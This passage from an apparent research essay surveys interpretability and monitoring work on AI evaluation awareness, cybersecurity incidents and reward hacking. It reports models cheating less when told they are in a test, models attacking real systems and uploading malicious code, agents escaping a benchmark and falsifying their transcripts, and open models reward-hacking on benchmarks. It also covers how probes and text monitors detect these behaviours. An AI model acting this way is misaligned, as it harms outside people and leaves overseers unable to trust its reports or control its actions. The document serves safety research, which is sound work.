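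Cheema objects that this still doesn't show how awareness changes the model's behaviour. A judge who reads an explanation about a test next to a refusal may conclude that awareness of the test shaped the refusal, but the model might have refused anyway. Even if awareness did shape 43% of the conversations, a reader couldn't tell whether it made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. To find out, a developer has to change the awareness and measure the behaviour again, as Anthropic did with the earlier models.

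An outside experiment suggests that the effect could be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, stating that it was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's changed little, from 57% to 53%. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards. The result comes from one task after a few days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative.

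OpenAI's research suggests that a model's behavior in a test depends on what it believes the test is for. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that all six models they studied behaved less safely in safety tests than in comparable real work. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose changed its success rate substantially, in one direction if the stated purpose was correct and in the other if it was wrong. The line Peralice added mentioned the purpose as well as the test, so the two results may be compatible.

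These findings complicate suppressing a model's awareness that it is being tested. A test can make a model look worse than it is, for example if the model thinks the test rewards finishing the task at any cost. A developer who suppressed only the model's general awareness of being tested might leave its mistaken belief about the test's purpose in place. Measuring this awareness can usefully warn developers that a test score may be unreliable, but it doesn't correct the score.

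### What investigators used after real incidents

In the summer of 2026, developers and outside testers disclosed that several models had attacked real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four cases (one from January) in which Claude was told it had no internet access, although a faulty setup had connected it. According to *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026), Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software, and an internal research model attacked outside systems.

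Anthropic found the incidents by searching text. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed one case. It then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. This found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. Running a verbalizer over that much text would have been impractical, and web addresses were a better clue than any feature.

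Internals are more relevant to explaining why a model carried on. A model that truly believed it was in a simulation has a different fault from one that suspected the system was real and attacked it anyway, even though both can produce the same commands. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

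In a separate incident, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking exercise. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer gives models internet access by default in its cyber tests, a precaution that did not require interpretability methods.

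Newer models behaved better, but the two organisations disagree about why. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) gives improved training and awareness of being evaluated as the two possible explanations. The models' actions can't settle this, because either would produce the same good behaviour in a test. Rerunning the exercise with that awareness suppressed would provide better evidence.

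Investigators of the largest incident apparently had no access to model internals. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity benchmark and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Staff from METR, an independent evaluator, and Redwood Research, a safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board, but couldn't run the main model involved. Henry searched METR's 91-page report and OpenAI's 51-page one and found no mention of activations or interpretability in either.

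The agents had looked into ways of falsifying their own transcripts, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Activations would have provided a record the agents could not edit in the same way, but somebody has to save them or keep the model available. Saving every activation isn't practical, so Henry favours probes that record specific concepts as the model runs. But monitoring text might have been enough to prevent the break-in. OpenAI believes its monitor of written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day earlier, but the monitor wasn't running.

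### Anthropic's change of priorities

Lindsey cites these investigations among the reasons for the change in Anthropic's interpretability work, announced on December 3, 2026. The team has put considerable effort into assessing the cybersecurity incidents, which often requires working out what a model was thinking or which part of its situation led it to act. Its priorities now include finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour and detecting misalignment that a model doesn't state. It also plans basic research on how models think and how their training generalises.

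Another reason is that written reasoning may become less reliable. Besides the evidence from Mythos 5.2, Lindsey cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this continues, comparisons in which reading the text works as well as reading internals will become less reassuring. But the new priorities are a plan and don't show that internal monitoring will make up for what text monitoring loses.

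### From detecting cheating to preventing it

Catching cheating during training is a natural use for reading internals, because a developer can pause a run or repair a task before the model learns from it. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a test on three of the most capable open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max. On three common agent benchmarks, the models engaged in reward hacking in 50% to 96% of attempts, for example by copying remembered solutions when told to solve the problem themselves.

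The researchers took the difference between average activations on simple artificial code examples to find a direction that accompanied the cheating. To check what the direction represented, they searched for internet text that strongly activated it, and found passages about computers designed to do well only on speed tests and about a program that hid information in images to cheat. The direction therefore seems to represent gaming a measure in general rather than a detail of the code examples.

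Goodfire reports that probes for this signal worked well outside their training data and caught cases that a language model missed when it read the written reasoning. Their advantage over a text monitor is therefore more than using less compute. Like deception probes, however, they may give false alarms when a model only reads about cheating or decides against it. Anthropic had to remove the same kind of false alarm from its own monitoring.

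OpenAI's internal monitoring uses probes as the first check and a language model as the second. An investigative agent and a further automated investigation can follow before people respond. A probe can reduce harm here if its alarm leads someone to stop the monitored agent in time, so the speed of the whole process matters as well as the probe's accuracy.

A convincing test of whether repairing flagged tasks prevents a model from learning to cheat would train one copy of the model with the repairs and another without them, then compare the two on new tasks using a judge that doesn't depend on the probe. It would also train a third copy with repairs based only on reading transcripts. Goodfire is still researching how far interventions based on its probes can reduce reward hacking.
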